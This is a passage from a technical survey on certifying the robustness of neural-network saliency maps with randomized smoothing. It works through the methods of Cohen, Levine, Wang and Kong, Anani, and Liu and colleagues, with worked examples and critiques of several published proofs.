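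Anani and colleagues object that defences of this kind come without guarantees. ROLL and the box penalty make proofs possible, but they have produced certificates only for small inputs, and they often reduced accuracy, whereas the large learning rate improved it. Accuracy falls partly because a penalty on interval widths also applies to looseness in the proof, so a network may have to give up useful non-linear behaviour merely because intervals approximate it poorly.

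Lee and colleagues' formula could test how the two approaches relate, since it applies to any small enough ReLU network without max pooling. Two such networks could be trained, one with a small learning rate and one with a large one, and their exact linear regions compared. The regions may not grow even if the maps become more stable, because a network can have many ReLUs that switch easily but barely affect the gradient. In that case, a proof based on regions could not certify the improvement, and only bounds on the size of each change in the gradient could.

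## Certifying a noise-averaged map

Interval bounds on a gradient map widen at every layer, so Wicker and colleagues could certify only small networks. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying an averaged map instead. It adds random noise to many copies of the image, computes a map for each copy and averages the results. The average can change only slowly as the image changes, even if the individual maps change abruptly. The proof works for any network because it doesn't depend on the network's internal structure.

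### The origin in label certification

Researchers first developed the method to certify labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, tightened the guarantees of two earlier versions. They turn any classifier into a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that the original classifier gives most often when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every pixel value of the image.

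Suppose there are only two labels, and the classifier returns "no entry" for a share s of the noisy copies, with s above one half. The smoothed label is then provably the same for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(s).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ(2) is about 0.977, a share of 97.7% and a σ of 0.25 give a radius of 0.5.

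The noisy copies form a cloud around the image, and a perturbation moves the cloud without changing its shape. The worst classifier for a given move has a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of the move. If a share s of the cloud lies on the "no entry" side, that boundary is σ·Φ⁻¹(s) from the centre. "No entry" keeps its majority until the centre reaches the boundary, and Cohen and colleagues prove that no other classifier with the same share can lose its majority sooner. Nobody can prove a larger radius from s alone, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its label just beyond R.

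This made certificates possible for large networks. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, a smoothed ResNet-50 labelled 67% of the images correctly. For 49% of the images, the label was correct and certified against every perturbation of length up to 0.5, which is enough to change 100 pixel values by about 13 grey levels each.

### From labels to scores

Levine and colleagues extended the argument to any function h with values between 0 and 1, such as one pixel's score in a rescaled saliency map. Write h̄(x) for the average of h over the noisy copies of image x. For every perturbation δ,

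|Φ⁻¹(h̄(x + δ)) − Φ⁻¹(h̄(x))| ≤ ‖δ‖₂ / σ.

The proof replaces each value of h with a coin flip that returns 1 with probability h and 0 otherwise. The averages stay the same, but the function now takes only two values, like a classifier with two labels, so the flat boundary is again the worst case.

If σ is 0.2, a perturbation of length 0.03 can change Φ⁻¹(h̄) by at most 0.15. An average score of 0.50 could then fall to 0.44, but an average of 0.95 could fall only to 0.93.

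The two-pixel network from the previous section shows how averaging removes jumps. Its second ReLU is off at the original image. Moving the image by 0.1 in the worst direction switches the ReLU on, and its derivative jumps from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.2, the ReLU is on for 31% of the noisy copies of the original image and 50% of the noisy copies of the moved image, so its averaged derivative rises gradually from 0.31 to 0.50 over the same distance.

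### From pairs of pixels to a guaranteed overlap

Let A and B be two pixels with average scores h_A and h_B, where h_A is higher. A perturbation of length up to ρ can lower Φ⁻¹(h_A) by at most ρ/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(h_B) by at most ρ/σ. A therefore stays at least level with B if the two are 2ρ/σ or more apart, which is the same as

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_A) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h_B.

Like CORGI, this test bounds the two scores separately. But here the proof uses only the two averages, and no tighter test is possible from those alone. A might score 1 on one side of a flat boundary and 0 on the other, while B does the opposite. A single perturbation would then lower A's average and raise B's as fast as the bound allows. A tighter certificate would need information about how the two scores vary together.

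To certify a whole map, rank its average scores and write h_[i] for the i-th largest. Levine and colleagues prove that at least i of the original top k positions remain in the top k if

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_[i]) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h_[2k−i].

The condition means that no position ranked 2k − i or lower can overtake any of the i highest-ranked positions. To prove that at least i of the original top k remain, suppose that fewer did. Then at least k − i + 1 newcomers would have entered the top k, all from below rank k, so at least one of them originally ranked 2k − i + 1 or lower. By the condition, the original top i still score at least as high as this newcomer, so they must be in the new top k too (ties aside). This contradicts the assumption that fewer than i remained.

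For example, a map could have the nine average scores 0.95, 0.80, 0.50, 0.40, 0.20, 0.08, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01. If k = 3, σ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.03, then 2ρ/σ = 0.3.

| i | h_[i] | Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_[i]) − 0.3) | h_[2k−i] | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.20 | yes |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.40 | yes |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | no |

At least two of the top three positions are therefore certain to remain. In the last row, the condition compares the third score with itself, so it can never certify the full top k. The counting argument allows a slightly better test, which compares with h_[2k−i+1] instead, because the lowest newcomer ranked at least one place below 2k − i. In the last row, this test compares 0.38 with 0.40 and still fails. For ρ = 0.02, however, the 0.38 becomes 0.42 and the better test certifies all three positions. On a photograph with tens of thousands of positions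 in the top k, the one-place difference in rank hardly matters.

### The sampling error

The theorem requires exact averages, but the user has only estimates from q noisy copies. Levine and colleagues bound the error with Hoeffding's inequality. For independent values between 0 and 1, the average of q samples misses the true mean by c or more with a probability of at most 2·exp(−2qc²). All n scores of the map have to be accurate at once, so they add up the n failure probabilities and set the total to 1 − p, where p is the desired confidence. Solving for c gives

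c = √( ln(2n/(1 − p)) / (2q) ).

The test then allows for an error of c in each of the two scores:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(h_[i] − c) − 2ρ/σ) − c ≥ h_[2k−i].

A photograph of 224×224 pixels has n = 150,528 colour values, and the map scores each of them separately. At 95% confidence, 50 noisy copies give c = 0.395. Two scores would then have to differ by at least 0.79, on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the perturbation were negligible. With this error, all three rows of the example fail, and the certificate does not guarantee any overlap. With 8,192 copies, c falls to 0.031, and the second row then passes, with 0.64 against 0.40.

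Halving c takes four times as many copies. The size of the image matters little because the number of copies needed grows only with its logarithm. For a traffic-sign image with 6,912 values, 8,192 copies still leave an error of 0.028. Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to run about 100,000 noisy copies of an image through a ResNet-50 on a single graphics card. At that speed, 8,192 copies take about 9 seconds, but a gradient map also needs a backward pass for each copy.

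### Why SmoothGrad gets an empty certificate

Averaging maps over noise was already popular because the result looks cleaner. SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, averages gradient maps over noisy copies, and its inventors suggested using 50. To apply their theorem, Levine and colleagues took absolute values and rescaled each copy's map so that its largest score was 1. Even with 8,192 copies, the certificates guaranteed almost no overlap. For a variant that averages squared derivatives, the best certified overlap was 0.00023, or about 7 of the top 30,106 values when k is 20% of all values.

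The rescaling is the likely cause. In a gradient map, a few derivatives are usually much larger than the rest, so rescaling the largest to 1 leaves almost all other scores close to 0. An error of 0.031 then makes average scores of 0.05 and 0.02 indistinguishable, although one is more than twice the other.

Sparsification removes this problem. Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the top fraction τ of scores in each noisy copy's map to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the maps. A pixel value's average score is then the fraction of noisy copies in which it ranks in the top τ, however large the individual derivatives are.

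A relaxed version supports this explanation. It also sets the low scores to 0 but keeps differences among the high ones. When Levine and colleagues left the largest scores as they were, the certificates again guaranteed almost nothing. With the top 1% of scores clipped to 1, the certificates were only slightly worse than with full sparsification, so the few extreme values had evidently caused most of the weakness.

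Sparsification also gives a rule for choosing τ. Suppose a value ranks in the top τ in at least half of the copies, so its average score is at least 0.5. Each copy's map contains τn ones, so the average scores add up to τn, and fewer than τn/t of them can exceed any threshold t. With ρ = 0.03, σ = 0.2 and 8,192 copies, the left side of the test is 0.32 for a score of 0.5. The value is therefore certain to rank within the top τn/0.32, or about 3.1τn. It is guaranteed a place in the top 20% if τ is at most about 6.4%. If the perturbation and the sampling error were both negligible, τ could be as high as 10%.

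Because the scores are 0 or 1, their true average could be bounded more tightly than Levine and colleagues do with Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any values between 0 and 1. The number of ones follows a binomial distribution, for which Cohen and colleagues use exact confidence limits. If a value ranks in the top τ in all 8,192 copies, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.969 on its true average score, while an exact binomial limit at the same overall confidence gives 0.998. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, this difference could add about 0.1 to the certified radius at σ = 0.2, more than three times the ρ in the ImageNet experiments. The gain is much smaller for average scores near 0.5.

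Another weakness of 0/1 scores is that they produce ties. With 50 copies, an average score can take only 51 values, so a large photograph has thousands of ties. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021), whose main aim is a guarantee for ℓ∞ perturbations, uses scores that fall gradually with rank. With 30 noisy copies, its maps kept 66% of the top positions under an attack, compared with 57% for Sparsified SmoothGrad.

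### Results on ImageNet

Levine and colleagues computed certificates for 64 ImageNet photographs and a standard ResNet-50, with k = 0.2n and ρ = 0.03. A perturbation of length 0.03 can change 58 of an image's 150,528 values by one grey level each. Changing every value by one level would require a perturbation of length 1.52.

At this scale, Sparsified SmoothGrad had substantial certificates and rescaled SmoothGrad had practically none. The reported overlaps are 60th-percentile guarantees, meaning 60% of the photographs had a guarantee at least that strong. With only 64 photographs, the percentile's 95% confidence interval runs from the 48th to the 72nd percentile of the sample.

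In attacks on CIFAR-10 images, the relaxed sparsified maps were much more stable than SmoothGrad maps. Maps made from squared derivatives were about as stable as the sparsified ones, even though their certificates on ImageNet were almost empty. For these maps, an empty certificate may only mean that the scores are too close together for this proof to work. The certificates also appeared loose against large perturbations.

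The gap between the certificate and the attack may be smaller than it looks, because the attack was handicapped. The attacker worked on a separately trained softplus network and averaged only 512 noisy copies, even for maps that averaged 8,192.

Training a network to keep its predicted label under attack does not adequately protect its saliency map. On MNIST, such training raised the map's top-k overlap under attack only from 57.3% to 58.5%. Levine and colleagues raised the overlap above 80% by training directly against attacks on the map, but this method provides no certificate.

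### Which map the guarantee covers

The certificate applies only to the averaged map, so an engineer who uses ordinary gradient maps has to switch to the averaged map to get a guarantee. The two maps can differ considerably. With σ = 0.2, the noise has a standard deviation of 51 grey levels, so the averaged map mostly reflects how the network responds to very noisy images.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a network trained only on clean images may mislabel noisy ones, and they trained theirs with noise. Levine and colleagues used an ordinary pre-trained network and defined each noisy copy's map by the class that scores highest for that copy. If the noise changes a copy's label from "no entry" to another sign, the copy contributes a map for the other sign. The certificate is still valid, because the theorem holds for any function with values between 0 and 1, but the average may mix explanations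 of different labels.

The guarantee also holds if an attacker changed the image by a length of up to ρ before the engineer received it. The engineer computes the map and the certificate from the altered image. Distance is symmetric, so the original lies within ρ of the altered image, and the certificate covers it. At least i of the top k positions in the engineer's map are therefore also in the top k of the original's averaged map. CORGI's certificates cover the original for the same reason.

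An attacker can still make the certificate less useful by choosing a perturbation that brings the scores closer together. Cohen and colleagues describe a similar attack on smoothed labels, in which the attacker pushes the noisy copies towards a tie so that the procedure declines to give a label. Neither attack can make the guarantee false, although there is a small risk that an unlucky random draw will.

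That risk stays at 5% only if the engineer draws new noise after receiving the image. If the software reuses the same 8,192 noise patterns, an attacker who knows them could search for an image whose estimated scores are unusually far from the true averages. The guarantee also compares an estimated map with an exact average. Estimated maps of the two images can differ by more, because the second map has its own sampling error.

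### Uniform noise and cosine similarity

*Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) uses a different noise distribution and similarity measure. It draws the noise uniformly from a ball of radius r and compares two maps by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if the maps point in the same direction. A high cosine doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. For example, the maps (6, 8) and (8, 6) have a cosine of 0.96, but their most important pixels differ.

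Their proof starts from two balls of noisy images, one around the original image and one around the perturbed image. The images in both balls contribute equally to the two averages, so only the images in exactly one of them can make a difference. If no single map is longer than M, the averaged map h can change by at most

a = M · V_U / V_S,

where V_U is the volume that lies in exactly one ball and V_S is the volume of a whole ball. From this, Wang and Kong conclude that the cosine is at least

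‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + a²).

The limit on a is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The formula gives the cosine for a change at right angles to the map, and a change that also shortens the map can turn it further. Take h = (1, 0) and a = 0.6. A change of (0, 0.6) leads to the map (1, 0.6), whose cosine with h is 0.86. The change (−0.36, 0.48) has the same length but leads to (0.64, 0.48), whose cosine with h is only 0.80. The correct lower limit is

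√(1 − a²/‖h‖²)

as long as a is smaller than ‖h‖. If a is larger, the map could even reverse its direction, and nothing is guaranteed.

The correction removes most of the published guarantees. An average of maps can't be longer than the longest of them, so ‖h‖ is at most M. For a to be smaller than ‖h‖, V_U must then be smaller than V_S, so the two balls must share more than half of their volume. In a space with many dimensions, even a small shift removes most of the overlap. Wang and Kong report bounds on the cosine of 0.17 to 0.64 for MNIST and ImageNet, with perturbations of 0.5 or more and values of r up to 3.5. In the most favourable case, an MNIST image with r = 3.5 and a perturbation of 0.5, the balls share about 5% of their volume, so the corrected formula guarantees nothing in any of these settings.

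The smoothed maps may still be as stable as Wang and Kong suggest. They tested 200,000 attacked MNIST images for each setting, and none violated the stated bound.

Uniform noise from a ball of this size is very weak when spread over a whole photograph. Its standard deviation for each value is about r/√n, which for an ImageNet photograph and r = 3.5 is 0.009, or 2.3 grey levels. Even if every noisy copy had the same map, the corrected formula would guarantee a cosine of 0.8 only for perturbations up to 0.007. A larger r would raise this limit proportionally but also make the copies noisier.

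In attacks on CIFAR-10 images, smoothing with r = 0.5 raised the top-k overlap of Integrated Gradients maps from 47% to 53% for an ordinary network, but reduced it from 71% to 67% for a network that had been trained to keep these maps stable.

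## Certifying each pixel separately

A guaranteed overlap of 80% does not show which pixels will remain among the top pixels. Anani and colleagues therefore certify each pixel separately. They treat a saliency map as a segmentation, which gives every pixel a label, such as "road" or "pedestrian" in a street scene. A sparsified map has only two labels, "important" and "unimportant". This allowed them to use a certification method developed for ordinary segmentation in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021).

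### Counting votes

The method has five steps:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value of the image.
2. Compute the saliency map of the noisy copy.
3. Label the top K% of its pixels "important" and the rest "unimportant".
4. Repeat this for n noisy copies and count the votes for each pixel's two labels.
5. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that its share of the votes, over all possible noise, exceeds a threshold τ. Otherwise abstain.

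The default settings are σ = 0.15, n = 100 and τ = 0.75. Suppose a pixel on the white bar of a "no entry" sign is in the top K% in 98 of the 100 copies, and a pixel at the edge of the bar is in the top K% in 60. The method certifies the first pixel as important and abstains on the second. A background pixel that is in the top K% in only one copy has 99 votes for "unimportant" and gets that label.

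These steps use only the finished saliency map, so they work with any method of producing one. The method can even be randomized, because Fischer and colleagues' theorem doesn't require a deterministic function.

Fischer and colleagues introduced the threshold because two simpler approaches had failed. One treats the whole map as a single label and looks for the map most copies share. With tens of thousands of pixels, hardly any two copies have identical maps, so no map has a majority. The other computes a radius for each pixel and reports the smallest, so one unstable pixel can ruin the certificate for the rest. If the method abstains on that pixel instead, the other pixels keep their guarantee.

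### From the threshold to the radius

Let p be the true vote share of a pixel's label. By the smoothing theorem, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) restates in an equivalent form, a perturbation of ℓ2 length r can reduce this share at most to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

The label therefore keeps its majority as long as r is at most σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Every certified pixel has a share above τ, so all of them are safe up to

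R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

Since Φ⁻¹(0.75) is about 0.674, the default settings give R = 0.15 · 0.674 ≈ 0.10. A pixel with a share of 0.99 would be safe up to a radius of 0.35, but the method gives every certified pixel the same radius.

Fischer and colleagues state a stronger theorem, repeated by Anani and colleagues, that the output for a certified pixel is the same everywhere within R. But the proof shows only that the label keeps its majority. A pixel with a share of 0.76 can fall to 0.51 at the edge of the ball, where the method would abstain on it. A pixel with a share of 0.70 can rise to 0.88 and qualify for certification. So a pixel certified as important can't turn into one certified as unimportant, but a second run on the perturbed image may certify a somewhat different set of pixels. Guaranteeing that a pixel's share stays above 0.75 throughout the ball would require a share above 0.91 at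 the original image.

### Fifty thousand tests at once

A photograph of 224×224 pixels requires 50,176 tests, one per pixel. Each test computes the probability of getting at least the observed number of votes if the true share were only 0.75. If the limit for this probability is 0.001, a pixel needs at least 89 of the 100 votes to pass. At that limit, about 50 pixels per photograph could still pass by luck.

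The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests, which gives about 2 · 10⁻⁸. A pixel then needs 96 votes. The chance of a wrong certificate anywhere in the map is at most 0.1%. This bound holds even though neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together, because adding up the individual risks doesn't require the tests to be independent.

Fischer and colleagues prefer the Holm correction, which starts with the pixel that has the strongest evidence and relaxes the limit slightly after each pixel passes. It hardly helps here, because a pixel with 95 votes would pass only after about 83% of all pixels had passed with 96 or more.

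The method also needs a few extra copies to guess each pixel's label before the test. Reusing them in the test would bias it towards the guessed label, which was chosen because it was common in those same copies. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024), an earlier paper by the same four researchers, uses separate sets of copies for this reason. That paper also reduces abstentions by falling back on a broader label, so that a pixel whose label varies between "rider" and "person" becomes "human". Saliency maps allow something similar, because a pixel that isn't reliably in the top 5% may still be reliably in the top 25%. Anani and colleagues overlay the certified maps for several values of K to show such a ranking.

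Sparsified SmoothGrad needed thousands of copies because its certificate compares the estimated scores of different pixels, and small differences are hard to measure. Here each pixel only has to beat a fixed threshold, so 100 copies are enough if almost all of them agree, unless the threshold is high. When Anani and colleagues raised τ to 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for every map method. This was unavoidable because a pixel with a true share of exactly 0.95 would get all 100 votes 0.6% of the time, far more often than the limit allows. At that threshold, even a unanimous vote needs at least 346 copies to pass. With 100 copies, τ can't exceed about 0.84, which caps the radius at about 0.15 for σ = 0.15.

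A user who can tolerate a few wrong pixels could use a looser correction. Fischer and colleagues describe one that limits the risk of exceeding a chosen number of errors. If up to 50 of the 50,176 pixels may be wrong, 94 votes are enough.

### Twelve map methods on five networks

Anani and colleagues compared 12 saliency map methods on ImageNet photographs. Five methods work backwards from the output: gradient maps, Guided Backpropagation (which keeps only positive gradients), Integrated Gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, and LRP. Five combine feature maps: CAM, Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Layer-CAM. The last two, Occlusion and RISE, hide parts of the image and record how the output changes.

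The team tested ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They did not apply LRP and CAM to the transformer because neither method extends to it directly. They used 100 photographs that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 had classified with high confidence, so the results may be less favourable on harder images. They computed each map at the input and at the last layer that still has a spatial layout, then stretched the coarser maps to the size of the image.

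The first measure is the share of pixels that the method certifies, whether as important or as unimportant. These are the results on ResNet-18 for four of the methods, together with their localisation, the second measure:

| Map method | How it scores a pixel | Map at the input | Map at the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Sums the feature maps, weighted by the final layer's class weights | Few pixels certified; localisation worse than chance | Near-perfect localisation at K = 10% |
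| Grad-CAM | Sums the feature maps, weighted by averaged derivatives | Few pixels certified; localisation worse than chance | Near-perfect localisation at K = 10% |
| LRP | Passes the class score back layer by layer, dividing it among each unit's inputs | Second-largest share certified; good localisation | Good localisation |
| RISE | Averages the class score over random masks that leave the pixel visible | Largest share certified; near-perfect localisation at K = 10% | Large share certified; good localisation |

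CAM and Grad-CAM were designed for the last feature maps, and at the input they have only the colour channels to combine, so their results at the final layer are the relevant ones. Grad-CAM++ and Layer-CAM had even more pixels certified at the final layer. At the input, almost no pixels were certified for the gradient-based methods other than LRP.

All methods had more pixels certified at the final layer, probably in part because these maps are coarse. For a standard ResNet, the final layer has only 7×7 positions, so stretching the map turns 49 scores into 50,176. The correction for 50,176 tests is much stricter than it needs to be. Ranking and certifying the 49 positions directly would require 92 votes for each instead of 96.

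RISE is probably stable because it already averages over 6,000 random masks. Certifying it therefore takes much more computation. With 100 noisy copies, one photograph requires 600,000 passes through the network, while CAM needs only 100. On the transformer, RISE at the final layer had the largest share of certified pixels at R = 0.10. The methods that combine feature maps did worse on the transformer than on the convolutional networks. Anani and colleagues suggest that a transformer's image patches lack the spatial structure of convolutional feature maps.

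They also tested radii of 0.17 and 0.22, which at τ = 0.75 require noise of about 0.25 and 0.33. Most methods had fewer certified pixels at these radii, because stronger noise makes the individual maps less consistent.

The share of certified pixels is not very informative when K is small, because even a method that ranks the pixels at random for every noisy copy can get many of them certified. At K = 5%, each pixel would be unimportant in about 95% of the copies, which is above the threshold of 75%. With 100 copies, about 44% of the pixels would get at least 96 votes and a valid certificate as unimportant. With 1,000 copies, nearly all of them would. At K = 50%, practically no pixels would be certified. With this threshold, the measure excludes random rankings only if K is at least 25%. Anani and colleagues use 50% to compare radii and 30% to compare networks, so neither comparison is affected.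 When K is below 25%, only the pixels certified as important are informative.

### Whether the certified pixels lie in the right place

For the second measure, Anani and colleagues joined four photographs of different classes into a 2×2 grid and computed the map for one of the classes. The certified localisation score is the share of pixels certified as important that lie in that class's photograph. Pixels spread evenly over the grid would score 0.25. The team made 100 grids for each method.

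At the final layer of the convolutional networks, gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation were among the most certifiable maps, yet they localised no better than chance. The maps were nearly constant, grid-like patterns that hardly depended on the image. Anani and colleagues attribute the patterns to max pooling. For a ResNet, a simpler explanation is possible. Its final layer feeds global average pooling, so the class score has the same derivative at every position of a feature map. A gradient map taken directly before the pooling is therefore flat, and whatever breaks the ties between positions is likely to break them the same way in every noisy copy.

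Conversely, ordinary gradient maps at the input had the best localisation score of the five methods that work backwards, although the certification method abstained on nearly all of their pixels. A high score may thus rest on very few pixels, so it needs to be read together with the share of pixels certified.

CAM and Grad-CAM were the only feature-map methods whose localisation at the final layer stayed above chance as the radius grew. Most methods improved as K decreased, partly for geometric reasons. At K = 50%, each noisy copy marks half of the grid as important, but the correct photograph fills only a quarter, so even a perfect map must place half of its important pixels elsewhere. The certified score can exceed this limit only because the certification method may abstain on the misplaced pixels. At K = 10%, all the important pixels can fit inside the correct photograph.

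Abstaining seems to remove bad evidence. Raising τ from 0.60 to 0.75 improved localisation for all methods except the feature-map methods at the input, which failed completely. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a similar effect inside networks. It certifies which neurons belong to a circuit, even if someone edits the dataset used to find the circuit, and abstains on unstable neurons. The neurons it left out responded to things that often appear with a class but don't define it.

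Anani and colleagues say the first two measures are certified too, so their values stay the same within the radius. That claim is too strong, for the reason given above. On a perturbed image, some certified pixels may drop below the threshold and others may rise above it, which changes both counts.

### Deleting the certified pixels

The third measure tests faithfulness by deleting the pixels certified as important, for instance by setting them to zero, and recording the network's confidence in the correct class. It starts with the pixels certified at K = 10%, then deletes those certified at 30% and 50%. If confidence drops steeply after the first deletion, the network probably relied on those pixels.

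For maps at the input of ResNet-18, LRP and RISE caused the steepest drop after the first deletion, and Grad-CAM caused the smallest. Anani and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM's pixels at the input have little to do with the class. But few of its pixels were certified there, so the test may have deleted less of the image. Deleting the same number of random pixels would show how much of each drop comes only from the number of pixels deleted.

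For maps at the final layer, the first deletion changed the predicted label for most methods, including gradient maps and Guided Backpropagation, which had localised at chance level. Anani and colleagues suspect that deleting a grid-like pattern damages the image so badly that the network fails regardless of where the relevant object is. A steep drop is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless the map also localises well. Considering all three measures, they judge LRP and RISE the best methods.

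### The radius beside CORGI's

Anani and colleagues don't state the range of their pixel values. If the values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 0.10 is enough to change one value by about 25 grey levels or 650 values by one level each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values of a photograph, it amounts to

0.10 / √150,528 ≈ 0.00026

per value, or about a fifteenth of a grey level. If they added the noise after the usual rescaling of ImageNet images, which divides the values by about 0.23, the radius would be only about a quarter as large.

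CORGI's radius of 0.0009 for the "no entry" sign is an ℓ∞ radius, so every value may change by that amount at once. How the two radii compare depends on the size of the image:

| Image | Values | Largest ℓ∞ change that ℓ2 ≤ 0.10 fully covers | Greatest ℓ2 length within ℓ∞ ≤ 0.0009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic sign, 48×48 | 6,912 | 0.0012 | 0.075 |
| Photograph, 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.00026 | 0.35 |

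On a traffic sign, an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.10 would contain every perturbation that CORGI covers, since the longest has length 0.075. It would also contain many others, such as a change of 25 grey levels to a single value. On a photograph, neither region contains the other. CORGI's radius allows about 3.5 times as much change as the ℓ2 radius when all values change equally, but the ℓ2 radius allows about 110 times as much as CORGI's when only one value changes.

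Even on the same image, Gu and colleagues' guarantee would cover the map of the clean image, while the pixel certificates, like those for Sparsified SmoothGrad, would cover a map built from noisy copies. With σ = 0.15, the noise added to a photograph has an ℓ2 norm of about 58, nearly 600 times the certified radius. A pixel certified as important may therefore be outside the top K% in the clean image's map.

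The guarantees also differ in strictness. CORGI guarantees that the top 15 of 576 positions stay exactly the same. To match this, the pixel method would have to set K to 2.6% and certify all 576 positions, 15 as important and 561 as unimportant. If the 15th and 16th positions have similar scores, they will often swap places under the noise, and the method will abstain on both. But it can still certify the rest of the map, whereas CORGI's strict certificate covers all 15 positions or none.

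Finally, the two methods obtain their radii differently. CORGI searches for the largest radius it can prove for a given image, so 0.0009 is a result. Anani and colleagues choose σ and τ beforehand, which fixes R at 0.10 for every image, and their result is the number of pixels certified at that radius. A larger R therefore doesn't mean that the maps are more stable. R was 0.10 for both RISE, which had the most pixels certified at the input, and Integrated Gradients, which had almost none.

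## Why noise-based certificates weaken when every pixel may change

Converting a Gaussian certificate from the ℓ2 to the ℓ∞ norm divides its radius by the square root of the number of values in the image, or about 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. In 2021, Liu and colleagues tried to avoid this loss with Rényi-Robust-Smooth, a method meant to certify the top-k overlap directly against ℓ∞ perturbations. Their proof has a gap, and two papers from 2020 imply that no other choice of noise could close it.

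### From noise to a guaranteed overlap

Like Sparsified SmoothGrad, Rényi-Robust-Smooth averages the saliency maps of many noisy copies of the image. In each copy's map, it replaces each raw score with a fixed score for its rank, v₁ for the highest, v₂ for the next, and so on. These fixed scores decrease down the ranking and add up to 1.

The proof borrows from differential privacy, a technique that adds noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data went into them. Here the noise should make it hard to tell whether a noisy copy came from the original image or from a perturbed one. The Rényi divergence measures how different two probability distributions P and Q are:

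D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · ln Σ Q · (P/Q)^α, with α > 1,

where the sum runs over all outcomes. It is 0 if P and Q are the same. As α approaches 1, it becomes the average of ln(P/Q) under P, which is the version that Liu and colleagues use for ℓ∞ perturbations. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time and a fair coin, this is 0.9·ln 1.8 + 0.1·ln 0.2 ≈ 0.37.

The proof first bounds the divergence between noisy copies of the original image and noisy copies of any allowed perturbed image. A position's average score is the probability of picking it by drawing one noisy copy, ranking its positions and choosing the one at rank j with probability v_j. This procedure only processes the noisy copy, which can't increase the divergence, so the same bound holds for the two averaged maps.

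What remains is to work out how much divergence it takes to damage the top-k set. The cheapest way to push out k₀ positions is to make the k₀ weakest positions inside the set and the k₀ strongest outside it equal. This takes a divergence of at least

t = −ln(1 − s + 2k₀·g),

where s is the sum of those 2k₀ scores and g is their geometric mean. If the noise keeps the divergence below t, fewer than k₀ positions can leave.

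Suppose a map's scores are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and k is 2. Pushing one position out of the top two means making 0.3 and 0.2 equal, so s = 0.5, g = √0.06 ≈ 0.245 and t ≈ 0.010. With Gaussian noise, a perturbation of ℓ2 length ρ causes a divergence of ρ²/(2σ²). For σ = 0.1, the top two positions are therefore certified against perturbations of length up to 0.014.

For ℓ∞ perturbations, Liu and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a generalised normal distribution, whose density falls off as exp(−|z/c|^b), where c sets its width. The shape b is 2 for a Gaussian, and larger values make the distribution flatter in the middle, with thinner tails. They used b = 10, σ = 0.1 and 50 noisy copies to smooth the gradient maps of VGG-16 on photographs from VOC2007, a collection with annotated objects. They report these overlaps:

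| Largest change to any value | Overlap stated as guaranteed | Overlap measured under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.672 | 0.674 |
| 0.03 | 0.508 | 0.656 |
| 0.04 | 0.271 | 0.628 |

The attack was a weak test because Liu and colleagues applied perturbations to the averaged map that were chosen to damage the top 2,500 positions of the plain gradient map. At 0.02, even this transferred attack brought the overlap to within 0.002 of the supposed guarantee, so an attack on the averaged map itself might well push the overlap below it.

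### A bound for one value applied to a whole photograph

The first step of Liu and colleagues' derivation has a gap. They calculate the divergence for a single number with generalised normal noise, shifted by L, and then apply the result to an entire image. But when the noise is independent for each value, the divergence for the image is the sum of the divergences for all its values.

For Gaussian noise this makes no difference. The terms L²/(2σ²) sum to the perturbation's squared ℓ2 length divided by 2σ², so the image can be treated as one number shifted by that length. With b = 10, the divergence for a small shift is still roughly proportional to L², so the total still depends on the perturbation's ℓ2 length, which can be 388 times its ℓ∞ size.

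The size of the error can be calculated from the paper's formula and settings, though this calculation is not a published result. A shift of 8/256, or 0.031, causes a divergence of about 0.183 in one value, or about 27,600 in total across the image's 150,528 values. The paper's formula, which multiplies the shift by e to allow for the change of norm, gives 3.12 for the whole image. Gaussian noise with the same σ would give a total of about 7,350, so the special shape of the paper's noise makes the total divergence nearly four times as large.

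No map could tolerate a divergence of 27,600 under the scoring rule. Even the lowest-ranked position gets a small positive score, which keeps t, the largest tolerable divergence, below about 12 for any k. With the divergences added correctly, the method can't certify a radius above 0.0007. If k is 2,500, as in the attack, t is at most 0.2 for an overlap of 0.508, and the radius is at most 0.00009, about a fortieth of a grey level. The uncorrected divergence of 3.12 would also be too large for that k, so the stated overlap must come from a different k or a different calculation.

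The number of noisy copies is a separate problem. Liu and colleagues also prove a theorem about sampling error, but with 50 copies it gives no guarantee unless every score is allowed an error of about 0.35, which is thousands of times larger than any score in their maps (at most 0.00008).

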